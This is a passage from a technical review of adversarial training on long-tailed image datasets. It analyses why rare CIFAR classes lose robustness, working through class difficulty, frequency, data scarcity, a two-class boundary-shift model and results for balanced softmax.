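- Low frequency: trucks supply only 0.7% of the training images, so training can lower the total loss more by favouring common classes.
- Lack of data: 100 photographs cover few of the shapes, colours and backgrounds that trucks come in.
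- Class difficulty: some classes look so much like others that a network defends them poorly even with thousands of images of each.

These causes need different remedies. Repeating the truck images or giving them more weight can offset low frequency, but neither adds new ones. The class-size term in balanced softmax is τ log nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of training images in class i and τ is a constant, often 1. If all classes are the same size, this term adds the same amount to every score and the predictions don't change. Balanced softmax therefore can't help a class that is difficult for reasons other than its size.

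### An experiment for each cause

Deleting truck images lowers both the number of trucks and their share of the training set, so comparing a long-tailed training set with the full one mixes low frequency with lack of data. Comparing two imbalance ratios has the same problem. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one while holding the others as steady as possible:

| Cause | Experiment | What stays the same |
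|---|---|---|
| Class difficulty | Train on all the data, with equal classes, and compare the classes | Number of images and share of each class |
| Lack of data | Shrink every class by the same factor | Share of each class |
| Low frequency | Use the same images of the rare class, but more often | Number of different images in the rare class |

### Class gaps on balanced data

Wu and colleagues trained a network adversarially on the full CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each class. Birds, cats and deer (classes 2, 3 and 4) had much lower robust accuracy than the other classes. Because every class had the same number of images, neither class frequency nor a relative shortage of data can explain the gap.

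Xu and colleagues give figures for four classes on the same balanced data. The robust errors are for PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

The ordinarily trained network misclassified every attacked image in all four classes. Adversarial training raised the clean error by 23.5 percentage points on cats and 4.3 on automobiles. Xu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training hurts difficult classes most. This is true in percentage points, but the relative increase was slightly larger for automobiles, whose error rose by a factor of 3.4, compared with 3.1 for cats.

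Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*. Under 20-step PGD, their ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats. Cats did badly in both experiments, but robust accuracy on ships was 13 points higher than in Xu and colleagues' network. Absolute scores on balanced data therefore depend on the training setup as well as the class.

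Cats are also weak across many training methods. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 published robust networks for CIFAR-10 without attacking them. Each image gets a score proportional to the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable other class, or zero if the network is wrong. The score is a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter the prediction, measured by its overall length rather than the largest change to any pixel. Cats had the lowest average score in 13 of the 17 networks, and automobiles had the highest in 10. These averages rank the classes in much the same way as robust accuracies do.

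*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* tested whether the design of a network affects which classes have above-average or below-average accuracy. It compared this pattern between pairs of networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was above 0.93 for all pairs of ordinarily trained designs, and it stayed above 0.97 when the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the penalty on large weights changed. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it was above 0.92 for all pairs of five adversarially trained networks. These results suggest that the pattern comes mainly from the data, but they are only indirect evidence about robustness because the comparisons used clean accuracy.

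### Why some classes are difficult

The most likely explanation is that some classes resemble each other. Zhi and colleagues mapped the internal features of an ordinarily trained network and found cats close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks. Such maps distort large distances, so they also attacked an adversarially trained network and recorded its mistakes in a robust confusion matrix. The network confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another much more often than it confused other classes. The attack could push an image towards any wrong class, and reaching a nearby class requires the smallest change to the image.

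Wu and colleagues saw something similar in their map of a network trained on balanced data. The cat images were spread out and partly overlapped with other classes, and under attack the bird, cat and deer images scattered more widely than those of the other classes.

If this explanation is right, the difficulty of a class also depends on the other classes in the dataset. Cats are hard to defend partly because the dataset also contains dogs, and would probably be easier to defend in a dataset of cats and vehicles.

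Difficulty also depends on how the network is trained. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of the deer class, that error fell but the class's clean error rose. Training on deer with a larger perturbation budget reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error. When they adjusted both the weights and the budgets of all classes during training, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and the average rose from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

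CFA, a 2023 method for balanced data, works similarly. According to Zhi and colleagues, it adjusts each class's perturbation budget and regularisation during training, based on that class's robust accuracy on a validation set. Such methods respond to low robust accuracy whatever its cause, whereas balanced softmax responds only to class size.

### A small balanced set as a control

Wu and colleagues ran a control that partly separates frequency from lack of data. They compared adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10, on a long-tailed version, and on a balanced set with as many images in total as the long-tailed one. At IR 50, the ratio in their main experiments, the class sizes would be:

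| Training set | Airplanes | Cats | Trucks | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Small and balanced | about 1,400 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 | about 14,000 |
| Long-tailed | 5,000 | 1,357 | 100 | 13,996 |

Accuracy was lower in every class on the small balanced set than on the full set. Each class still made up a tenth of the images, so the drop shows the effect of having less data. On the long-tailed set, both clean and robust accuracy fell from head to tail, and the head classes were more robust than in the balanced experiments.

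The gain in the head classes is the best evidence here that frequency matters by itself. The long-tailed set has no more airplanes than the full one, and it has far fewer images overall, which should make a network worse. The main change in the airplanes' favour was that other classes became rarer. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to prediction bias. A network trained mostly on common classes tends to predict them, so an attacker has more trouble making it classify an airplane as something else. The same bias makes it easier to get a truck classified as an airplane, so the gain doesn't mean the network has learned to recognise airplanes better.

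The control is less conclusive for the tail. The long-tailed set has 100 trucks and the small balanced set has 1,400, so trucks in the long-tailed set are both a smaller share of the data and fewer in number. A balanced set with 100 images of every class would hold the number of trucks constant, but it would contain only 1,000 images in total, leaving the network less data for learning features that all classes share, such as edges and textures. A class's share is its size divided by the total, so changing the share always means changing at least one of the two.

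The two smaller sets contain almost the same number of cats, and cats make up a similar share of each, at 9.7% and 10%. Yet Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy on cats with long-tailed training than with the full balanced set, even though the network had seen barely a quarter as many of them. They attribute this to cats outnumbering classes 4 to 9. At IR 50 there are 2.4 cats for every dog, compared with one for every dog in a balanced set. A class's frequency relative to the classes it resembles may therefore matter more than its share of the whole dataset.

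Wu and colleagues corrected a trained network for class size, and the result also points to prediction bias. Clean accuracy rose by 11.9 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3. The network got no new images or further training, so lack of data can't have caused the errors that the correction removed. The gain under attack was only about a fifth of the clean gain, so lack of data and class difficulty could explain much more of the errors under attack than of the clean errors.

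### The same rare images, used more often

Cho and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of class frequency in the tail. They resampled CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10 so that every class had the same number of entries, repeating images from small classes and dropping some from large ones. With their settings, each class would have 250 entries, five times the size of the rarest class. Resampling adds no new images, so the ten rarest classes, which they define as the tail, still have only 50 to 61 different images each.

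They trained a ResNet-18 on this set with standard adversarial training. These are robust accuracies under 20-step PGD, with the last two columns derived from the first two:

| Training | All classes | Ten rarest | Other ninety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original long-tailed set | 17.31% | 7.7% | 18.4% | 10.7 points |
| Balanced softmax, original long-tailed set | 18.04% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 6.3 points |
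| Standard, balanced resample | 14.94% | 14.1% | 15.0% | 0.9 points |

Cho and colleagues emphasise that the resampled set scored higher than balanced softmax on the tail, 14.1% against 12.4%, despite its lower overall score. This 1.7-point lead is weak evidence because, with 1,000 tail test images, its standard error is about 1.5 points. The two methods also differ in both loss and data.

Comparing the two standard runs is more informative. Resampling raised robust accuracy on the tail from 7.7% to 14.1%, a gain of more than four standard errors, and clean accuracy on the tail from 20.4% to 34.6%. Resampling adds no new photographs, so much of the original deficit must have come from how seldom training used the tail images compared with the others.

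The gap almost disappeared, although the largest classes still had about five times as many different images as the smallest. About a third of the narrowing came from the other ninety classes getting worse. Those classes lost both images and frequency, so either loss, or both, could explain their decline.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the run on the resampled set also lasted 30 epochs instead of 100 and used batches of 32 images instead of 128. Cho and colleagues built the resampled-set network as a teacher for their self-distillation method and did not design the experiment to separate the causes. Training another network on the original set for 30 epochs with batches of 32 would show how much these two settings contributed.

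The result may not carry over to stronger imbalance. At IR 50, the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT has only 10 images, and a network that sees each of them 25 times as often still sees only 10 different pictures. Cho and colleagues tested balanced softmax at four ratios, always with 500 images in the largest class:

| IR | Images in the rarest class | Robust accuracy on the ten rarest |
|---|---|---|
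| 5 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 12.4% |
| 20 | 25 | 10.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 4.2% |

Balanced softmax is meant to offset class frequency, so the steep fall suggests that lack of data matters more as the tail gets thinner. However, the fall may also occur because the correction becomes less complete as the imbalance grows. Standard training on a balanced resample at each imbalance ratio would be a better test. Cho and colleagues also trained teachers on sets where every class was cut to the size of the rarest, but they report only the accuracy of the student networks.

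### The fixed order of the classes

Because CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, the usual recipe for CIFAR-10-LT always makes trucks the rarest class and cats the fourth most common. Wu et al., Cho et al., Yue et al. and Wang et al. all describe results with this order. Running more random seeds doesn't separate class frequency from class difficulty, because each class has the same size in every run.

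The order puts an easy class, automobiles, near the top. In Xu and colleagues' balanced experiment, robust accuracy was 65.7% on automobiles and averaged 41.1% on the other nine classes, a gap of almost 25 points. The difficult classes, birds, cats and deer, come just below automobiles in the order. A study that counts the eight rarest classes as the tail includes all three. It would probably find a gap between head and tail even with equal data, so its robustness gap overstates the effect of imbalance.

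If the tail contains only trucks, the bias probably goes the other way. Wu and colleagues did not find trucks among the weakest classes on balanced data, and a difficult class with only 100 training images might do even worse. However, the accuracy of standard adversarial training on trucks at IR 50 is already so low that a further drop would be hard to see.

The dog and ship classes show how class difficulty can hide the effect of rarity. The balanced figures below come from Xu and colleagues, and the long-tailed figures come from Wang and colleagues' standard adversarial training at IR 10.

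| Class | Robust accuracy, 5,000 images each | Training images at IR 10 | Robust accuracy at IR 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 33.6% | 1,391 | 14.7% | 18.9 points |
| Ship | 59.2% | 645 | 17.1% | 42.1 points |

Compared with the balanced results, ships lost more than twice as many points as dogs under long-tailed training. The long-tailed results alone don't show this, because ships still do slightly better than dogs there, with fewer than half as many training images. The two papers used different training setups and test sets, so the losses are approximate, but the difference between them is large.

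Correcting for class size may also make class difficulty more visible. With Wang and colleagues' method, TAET, ships were the most robust of the five rarest classes and dogs the least, although dogs were the most common of the five. Ships were also much more robust than dogs on the balanced data.

Wu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training on long-tailed data helped cats, but Yue and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10-LT and found cats the least robust class, even though they have far more training images than the classes that follow them in the dataset's order. These results may differ because methods that correct for class size remove much of the advantage cats get from outnumbering dogs and deer, while cats still resemble those animals. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness under balanced softmax, so they designed TAET to identify weak classes by their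 average training loss rather than their size.

CIFAR-100 also numbers its classes alphabetically, and its long-tailed version gives higher-numbered classes fewer examples, so the ten rarest classes are always those from train to worm. If those ten are easier than average, Cho and colleagues' resampling experiment underestimates the harm from lack of data.

### Changing the order

A direct control would keep the ten class sizes but change which class gets which size, most simply by reversing the order. At IR 50, trucks would then have 5,000 training images, airplanes 100, dogs 878 and cats 368. If trucks do badly now because they are rare, they should do better after the reversal, and airplanes should do much worse.

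More orders would allow an estimate for each cause. Suppose that the robust accuracy of class c, when it has the r-th largest size, is roughly

R = m + d_c + s_r

Here m is the overall average, d_c is the effect of the class's difficulty and s_r is the effect of its size. Ten training sets are enough for every class to take every size once. Averaging the results for one size over all ten classes cancels the difficulty terms, and averaging the results for one class over all ten sizes cancels the size terms. The size effect would still combine frequency with lack of data, so separating them would also require training on a balanced resample of each set.

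The formula assumes that class size affects every class equally, but the results for cats suggest that it doesn't. Rotating the order would make deer the next most common class after cats in nine of the ten sets, so cats would nearly always outnumber one of the classes most similar to them. Random orders would vary which similar classes are common together, and repeated runs would show whether a class does worse when similar classes are common.

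A cheaper step is to train one more network on the full balanced dataset with the same method, and to report the loss for each class:

R_c (balanced) − R_c (long-tailed)

This removes each class's usual difficulty from the comparison, but it doesn't account for how that difficulty changes when similar classes become rarer. It requires one extra training run per method, on about 3.6 times as many images at an imbalance ratio of 50.

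Wu and colleagues suggested in 2021 studying class difficulty and class size together. In 2024, Yue and colleagues still called it an open question whether long-tailed data widens the class gaps seen on balanced data. Cho and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their work dealt only with the amount of data and left differences in class difficulty for later.

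## Why adversarial training shifts the boundary against rare classes

When a common class and a rare class overlap, a classifier makes fewer total mistakes by assigning ambiguous cases to the common class. Attacks make more cases ambiguous, so adversarial training moves the boundary further into the rare class's region than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class model in which the classes differ only in frequency.

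### A model with two classes

Cho and colleagues model a common class, +1, and a rare class, −1. The common class is r times as frequent as the rare one, where r is the imbalance ratio. Each input is a list of n numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is η in the common class and −η in the rare class. The attacker can change each number by at most ε, which is smaller than η.

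A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b and predicts the common class if the total is positive. All n numbers are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal weights. With weights of 1/√n, the sum before adding b has variance 1 and a mean of √n·η in the common class and −√n·η in the rare class. This leaves only b to choose, and a positive b raises the total for every input, which moves the boundary into the rare class.

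Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Without an attack, the error rates are

common class: Φ(−√n·η − b)

rare class: Φ(−√n·η + b)

The overall error counts the common class r times as heavily. At its minimum, a tiny increase in b removes as many errors from the common class as it adds to the rare one:

r × φ(√n·η + b) = φ(√n·η − b)

where φ is the normal density, proportional to exp(−z²/2). Taking logarithms gives

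ln r = ½(√n·η + b)² − ½(√n·η − b)² = 2√n·η·b

so the best constant for ordinary training is

b = ln r / (2√n·η)

The strongest attack lowers every number by ε if the input belongs to the common class and raises every number by ε if it belongs to the rare class. Either way the sum moves √n·ε towards the wrong side. The attacked classes are still normal with variance 1, but their means are now only √n·(η − ε) from zero. Repeating the calculation with η − ε in place of η gives the best constant for training against the attack:

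b = ln r / (2√n·(η − ε))

The numerator is the same as in standard training, but the denominator is smaller, so adversarial training shifts the boundary further against the rare class. If r is 1, both shifts are zero. If ε is close to η, the adversarial shift is so large that the classifier assigns nearly everything to the common class.

### The shift in numbers

Cho and colleagues illustrated the model with n = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5. At an imbalance ratio of 5, the formulas give these accuracies:

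| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shift b | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Clean accuracy, common class | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Clean accuracy, rare class | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| Robust accuracy, common class | 89.9% | 96.7% |
| Robust accuracy, rare class | 55.5% | 33.3% |
| Robust accuracy, training mix | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Robust accuracy, equal weights | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Adversarial training meets its objective by raising robust accuracy over the training mix by 2 points. Robust accuracy rises by about 7 points on the common class and falls by 22 on the rare class, but the common class has five times the weight in the training mix. With equal weights, the average falls by almost 8 points. If b were zero, robust accuracy would be 76.0% on both classes.

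The identity from Zhang and colleagues for the difference between the balanced and training objectives links the last two rows. With two classes, its sum has a single term:

(1/2 − 1/(r + 1)) × (rare-class error − common-class error)

At r = 5 the weight is one third. The robustness gap is 34.4 points after ordinary training and 63.4 after adversarial training, so the identity gives 11.5 and 21.1 points, which match the differences between the last two rows of the table apart from rounding. Adversarial training nearly doubles the amount by which the training objective overstates balanced performance.

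The rare class loses robustness faster under adversarial training as the imbalance grows:

| Imbalance ratio | Rare-class robust accuracy, ordinary training | Rare-class robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 33.3% |
| 50 | 25.0% | 2.0% |

More than half of the attacked rare-class inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary once the class ratio exceeds 7.4 under ordinary training, or 2.7 under adversarial training. Cho and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions to samples drawn from the model at ratios of 1, 2 and 5, and accuracy on the rare class followed the same pattern.

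### Can adversarial training leave the tail less robust?

Cho and colleagues state as a corollary that adversarial training on long-tailed data leaves the rare class less robust than ordinary training does. In their model, this always holds when r is above 1. They tested it on CIFAR-10-LT by training networks both ways at several imbalance ratios and attacking them with PGD at a budget of 2/255. The adversarially trained networks were more robust overall, but the ordinary networks were more robust on the tail.

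Low clean accuracy helps explain how an adversarially trained network can do worse than an ordinary one on a rare class under a weak attack. The adversarially trained network in Cho and colleagues' main experiment recognised only 12.7% of unattacked trucks, so its robust accuracy on trucks can hardly exceed that figure at any budget. An ordinary network that recognises many more trucks can lose most of them to a weak attack and still score higher. The networks in the main experiments were trained with a budget of 8/255. If those in this check were too, they lost clean accuracy to a defence against an attack four times as large as the one used to test them.

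The corollary can't hold at the usual test budget of 8/255. Wu and colleagues' ordinary network scored zero at that budget, so an adversarially trained network can't do worse. Standard adversarial training reached only 1.0% on attacked trucks, but that is still above zero.

The model does not capture this because all its features are alike. Each has a mean larger than the budget, so no attack within the budget can reverse the sign of that mean, and standard and adversarial training end up with the same weights. Adversarial training changes only b. On balanced data it would change nothing, whereas it gives real networks some robustness that they otherwise lack.

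Zhang and colleagues use a richer model in which some features have a mean μ₁ above the attack budget and others have a mean μ₂ below it. An attacker can reverse the weaker features on average, but not the stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues show that adversarial training with this budget moves weight from the weaker features to the stronger ones.

An invented example with both kinds of feature shows how the corollary can hold at a small budget and fail at a large one. Take the two features from before, with means of ±1, and add 100 weak ones with means of ±0.3. Keep the imbalance ratio at 5, and let adversarial training use the same budget as the test. The best linear classifiers then have these robust accuracies:

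| Budget | Training | Common class | Rare class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 87.4% | 7.5 points |
| 0.2 | Adversarial | 97.9% | 83.6% | 14.4 points |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 10.3% | 4.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 96.7% | 33.3% | 63.4 points |

The ordinary classifier uses all 102 features and gets about 99.9% of clean inputs right in both classes. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can reverse every weak feature, and the 100 small reversals together defeat the classifier. Adversarial training discards the weak features and keeps the two strong ones, which makes the rare class eight times as robust but also makes the gap between the classes ten times as large. The boundary shifts against the rare class at both budgets, but at the larger one the rare class gains more from the better features than it loses from the shift.

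### What the other assumptions do

Equal variances make the two classes equally difficult. If the classes are equally common but one has a standard deviation of 1.5, with n = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, moving from ordinary to adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on the more variable class from 69.9% to 62.1% and raises it on the other from 73.7% to 82.9%. Adversarial training can therefore push the boundary against a difficult class even when the classes are balanced, which fits the low robust accuracy of cats on the full CIFAR-10. The two effects add up when the rare class is also the more variable one, but a rare class that varies less than the common one may lose less than the theorem predicts.

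The theorem also assumes that the classifier has learned both distributions exactly, so it describes the effect of low class frequency but not the effect of having few examples. In practice, correcting for frequency doesn't recover all the lost robustness. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the network that Li and colleagues trained with balanced softmax scored 31.15% over all classes under AutoAttack, compared with 37.75% when the training set was balanced and had the same total number of images.

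The theorem also assumes a linear classifier, which has one constant to adjust, so its boundary moves by the same distance everywhere. A deep network can move its boundary towards trucks in one region but not in another, and it has to separate trucks from nine other classes. The theorem is best read as a prediction about the direction of the shift. It can't be used to predict how many points a given class of photographs will lose.

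### A larger training budget for the rare class

Cho and colleagues' calculation gives both classes the same budget. Zhang and colleagues, in the theory behind their RobustLT method, worked out which unequal training budgets would return b to zero. Call the budgets ε₊ for the common class and ε₋ for the rare one, and let K be the imbalance ratio and σ the standard deviation of each feature. L is the sum of the absolute weights, and A is the average of the feature means, weighted by the classifier's weights. After the attack, the classes lie at average distances of (A − ε₊)L and (A − ε₋)L from a boundary with no shift. Setting b to zero in the condition for the minimum gives

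(A − ε₊)² − (A − ε₋)² = 2σ² log K / L²

The right-hand side is positive, so the rare class needs the larger budget. Attacking it harder in training brings more of its examples close to the boundary. Moving the boundary towards them would then cause more errors, which compensates for the class having few examples.

From this condition Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the extra budget:

ε₋ − ε₊ ≤ √2 · σ · √(log K) / L

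They describe the extra budget as proportional to √(log K), but the derivation supports only the upper limit. The exact value can grow faster. For 50 features with means of ±1, a standard deviation of 1 and a common-class budget of 0.4:

| Imbalance ratio K | Extra budget, exact | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.254 |
| 50 | 0.149 | 0.396 |
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.429 |

Between K = 5 and K = 50, the limit rises by a factor of 1.6 and the exact value by a factor of 2.6. A rule based on √(log K) correctly increases with K, but the theory doesn't determine its functional form.

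Suitable budgets don't always exist. In Cho and colleagues' example with two features and a ratio of 5, the right-hand side of the condition is 1.61, but the left-hand side can't exceed 1, even if training leaves the common class unattacked. Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees budgets that both balance the classes and favour the stronger features, but it requires the classes to be far enough apart, given the imbalance between them.

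Zhang and colleagues bound the balanced robust risk by a sum of three terms: the loss that training reduces, the skew given by the identity, and how much the attacked images change from one training round to the next. The two-class theorem does not include this last term, which is large early in training, when the network changes quickly. They therefore also raise the budget gradually from zero.

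### Smaller weights for rare classes

In a deep network, the last layer plays the part of the linear classifier. Wu and colleagues write the score of class i as

zᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖ · ‖f(x)‖ · cos θᵢ + bᵢ

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the image's feature vector and θᵢ is the angle between the two. They measured the weight lengths in an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-LT and found that they roughly decrease from head to tail, as others had found with ordinary training.

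A shorter weight vector moves the boundary much as b does in the two-class model. Suppose the weight vectors for airplanes and trucks are at right angles, with no constants bᵢ. If they have the same length, the boundary is 45 degrees from each. If the airplane vector is 1.5 times as long, the boundary is only 34 degrees from the truck vector, so a feature vector 40 degrees from the truck vector and 50 from the airplane vector is classified as an airplane. An attack on a truck image then needs to turn the features less to cross the boundary.

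Adding a constant to the truck score can move the boundary back, but Wu and colleagues argue that an attack can reduce the constant's influence by lengthening the features. The constant doesn't grow with the length of the features, while the advantage of the longer airplane weights does. They measured the ratio of each image's feature length after an attack to its length before, and this ratio tended to be higher when the attack succeeded. This correlation could also arise if successful attacks lengthen the features for some other reason.

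Unequal weight lengths cause only part of the bias. A cosine classifier scores each class by the angle between the feature and weight vectors and ignores their lengths, yet when Wu and colleagues trained one without correcting for class size, accuracy still dropped clearly in the tail. Subtracting a class-size term from its scores after training raised clean accuracy from 63.17% to 75.51% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.13% to 31.24%. Much of the bias in that network must therefore have been in the angles.

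Li and colleagues' maps of the features of attacked images also suggest that the boundary shifts against rare classes, though they don't measure the shift. After training on balanced data, each class covers an area of similar size, but after long-tailed training the head classes spread into the space around the tail classes.

### The extra loss of clean accuracy in the tail

The two-class model predicts that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on the rare class and slightly raises it on the common one. In the example above, accuracy on the rare class falls from 80.1% to 60.9%, and accuracy on the common class rises from 97.6% to 99.5%.

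Wu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy for each class of CIFAR-10-LT after ordinary and adversarial training. It declined from head to tail in both cases, and adversarial training reduced it most in the tail. This result is the closest match between the theorem and a deep network, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of attack and no class starts from zero. However, rare classes could also lose more clean accuracy because robust features are harder than ordinary features to learn from 100 photographs, and the plot isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

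If the theorem applies, a stronger attack in training should reduce clean accuracy more when the data are more imbalanced. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps in training from 1 to 10, clean accuracy fell from 64.94% to 57.61% on CIFAR-10-LT, with an imbalance ratio of 50, but only from 47.96% to 45.31% on CIFAR-100-LT, with a ratio of 10. These results are in the predicted direction, but the two datasets differ in much besides the ratio, and the accuracies are averages over all classes.

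In Cho and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10-LT, AWP's clean accuracy over all classes was 1 point below that of standard adversarial training (51.69% against 52.71%), but its clean accuracy on trucks, the rarest class, was less than half as high (5.3% against 12.7%). AWP also had higher robust accuracy overall but lower robust accuracy on trucks, as in the two-class model. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 10, where AWP lowered clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes from 20.4% to 16.2% but slightly raised robust accuracy on them, from 7.7% to 8.5%.

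### Where attacked tail images go

A shifted boundary produces errors mostly in one direction. In the two-class example at a ratio of 5, with 1,000 attacked test inputs per class, the adversarially trained classifier assigns 667 rare-class inputs to the common class and 33 common-class inputs to the rare class. After ordinary training, the figures are 445 and 101.

Deep networks show the same asymmetry. Zhao and colleagues computed a robust confusion matrix on CIFAR-10-LT and found that attacked tail images are often misclassified as head classes, and often as particular ones. PGD contributes to this because it concentrates on the rival classes with the highest predicted probabilities, and a network trained mostly on airplanes and automobiles tends to assign higher probabilities to those two.

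Resemblance between classes makes the effect of class frequency harder to isolate. Automobiles are the second most common class in CIFAR-10-LT and probably also the class that looks most like trucks. If the network labels an attacked truck an automobile, either frequency or resemblance could be the cause. Reversing the order of the classes would help to separate the two, because automobiles would then be the second rarest class.

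### Do biased attacks make the bias worse?

If the network is biased towards head classes partway through adversarial training, most attacks on tail images will push them towards head classes, and the next update will train the network on those attacked images. Li et al., Zhang et al. and Zhao et al. all suggest that this loop amplifies the original imbalance.

Li and colleagues recorded how a ResNet-18 classified the attacked images during training. On the full CIFAR-10, the predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes, while on CIFAR-10-LT most of them were head classes. The training attacks are therefore uneven, but some unevenness would occur without any bias. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the two most common classes supply 59% of the training images, so a network that classified every attacked image correctly would still predict those two classes 59% of the time.

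Zhang and colleagues mapped the attacked images of two networks and found that tail-class images covered a narrower range in the network with the stronger bias. The range widened when they gave tail classes a larger attack budget. But a larger budget lets an attack move images further in any case, so the widening is weak evidence about the loop.

Changing the attack without changing the rest of training is a more direct test. Wu and colleagues did this by adding the class-size term of balanced softmax to the loss that guides the attack, to the loss that updates the weights, or to both. These results are for CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50:

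| Class-size term added to | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 62.29% | 26.78% |
| Attack loss only | 64.09% | 27.31% |
| Weight-update loss only | 71.33% | 27.82% |
| Both losses | 73.00% | 28.28% |

Correcting the weight updates raised clean accuracy by 9 points, while correcting the attack raised it by less than 2. Under AutoAttack the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively, but differences this small are uncertain because Wu and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. A second correction multiplies each score by a factor based on class size. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 29.45% when used only in the weight updates, but lowered it to 25.96% when used only in the attack. Using it in both gave 27.21%, so changing the attack removed most of the benefit.

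Li and colleagues designed REAT partly to break the loop. After each epoch, REAT counts how many attacked training images the network assigned to each class. In the next epoch it gives a class less weight in the attack's loss if its count was high. The weight is inversely proportional to

Eᵢ = (1 − βᵢ^mᵢ) / (1 − βᵢ), with βᵢ = (nᵢ − 1)/nᵢ

where mᵢ is the count for class i and nᵢ is its number of training images. Li and colleagues report that, combined with losses designed for long-tailed data, this increased the number of attacked images classified as tail classes fivefold.

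Reweighting the attack had little effect on robustness. With balanced softmax in the weight updates, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.15% to 31.68%. The standard errors over three runs were 0.49 and 0.33 points, so the gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference. Four other ways of reweighting gave 31.05% to 31.50%. REAT reached 32.08% only after Li and colleagues added a separate term that pushes the features of tail classes away from those of other classes.

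As printed, the reweighting formula should leave the attack almost unchanged. It multiplies the whole loss of an image by one positive number, which doesn't change the sign of the gradient, and PGD uses only that sign. Li and colleagues saw the predictions change a great deal, so their code may apply the weights differently.

In these experiments, correcting the weight updates improved clean accuracy much more than correcting the attack did, and any gain in robustness from correcting the attack was close to the noise. All the figures are averages over ten classes, so a larger effect on trucks might not show up in them. A cleaner test of the loop would aim the training attacks at each wrong class equally often, keep the weight-update loss unchanged and report robust accuracy for every class.

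## How far rebalanced training closes the gap

If tail classes are less robust because they are rare in training, correcting for rarity should close most of the gap. If they are less robust because they have too few distinct images, that correction should leave much of the gap, and more varied images should help. Each training method for long-tailed data targets one or more supposed causes, so its results are evidence about those causes, though the evidence is indirect because most methods change several things at once.

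### Balanced softmax

Balanced softmax corrects for class frequency only. For an attacked image with correct class y, the loss is

L = −log [ n_y^τ · exp(z_y) / Σ nᵢ^τ · exp(zᵢ) ]

where zᵢ is the network's score for class i, nᵢ is the number of training images in that class and τ is a constant. Multiplying by nᵢ^τ has the same effect as adding τ log nᵢ to the score. The adjustment applies only during training. At test time the network predicts the class with the highest plain score.

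Suppose the only classes are airplanes, with 5,000 images, and trucks, with 100. Let τ be 1, and let the network give both classes the same score on some image:

| | Ordinary softmax | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "truck" | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if the image is a truck | 0.69 | 3.93 |
| Loss if the image is an airplane | 0.69 | 0.02 |

On truck images, the large loss pushes the truck score up. The truck score has to exceed the airplane score by log 50, about 3.9, before the truck's adjusted probability reaches even 50%. On airplane images, the loss is already close to zero when the two scores are equal, so training does little to raise the airplane score further. Without the adjustment at test time, trucks keep the advantage they gained in training.

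In Cho and colleagues' two-class model, this correction with τ = 1 exactly cancels the boundary shift. At an imbalance ratio of 5, robust accuracy would rise from 33.3% to 76.0% on the rare class and fall from 96.7% to 76.0% on the common one, so a third of the gap would close through the common class's losses. Real networks should behave similarly if frequency is the only cause of their gap.

### Large clean gains, small robust gains

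In 2021 Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with many techniques that other researchers had developed for long-tailed data without attacks. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio (IR) of 50, averaged over all classes:

| Change to standard adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 28.15% |
| Class-size term added to each score (balanced softmax) | 74.46% | 30.55% |
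| Scores multiplied by a factor based on class size | 73.11% | 28.62% |
| Last layer retrained for one epoch on evenly sampled classes | 70.88% | 28.59% |
| Larger margin required for rare classes | 63.24% | 28.70% |
| Rare classes sampled more often throughout training | 58.62% | 24.25% |

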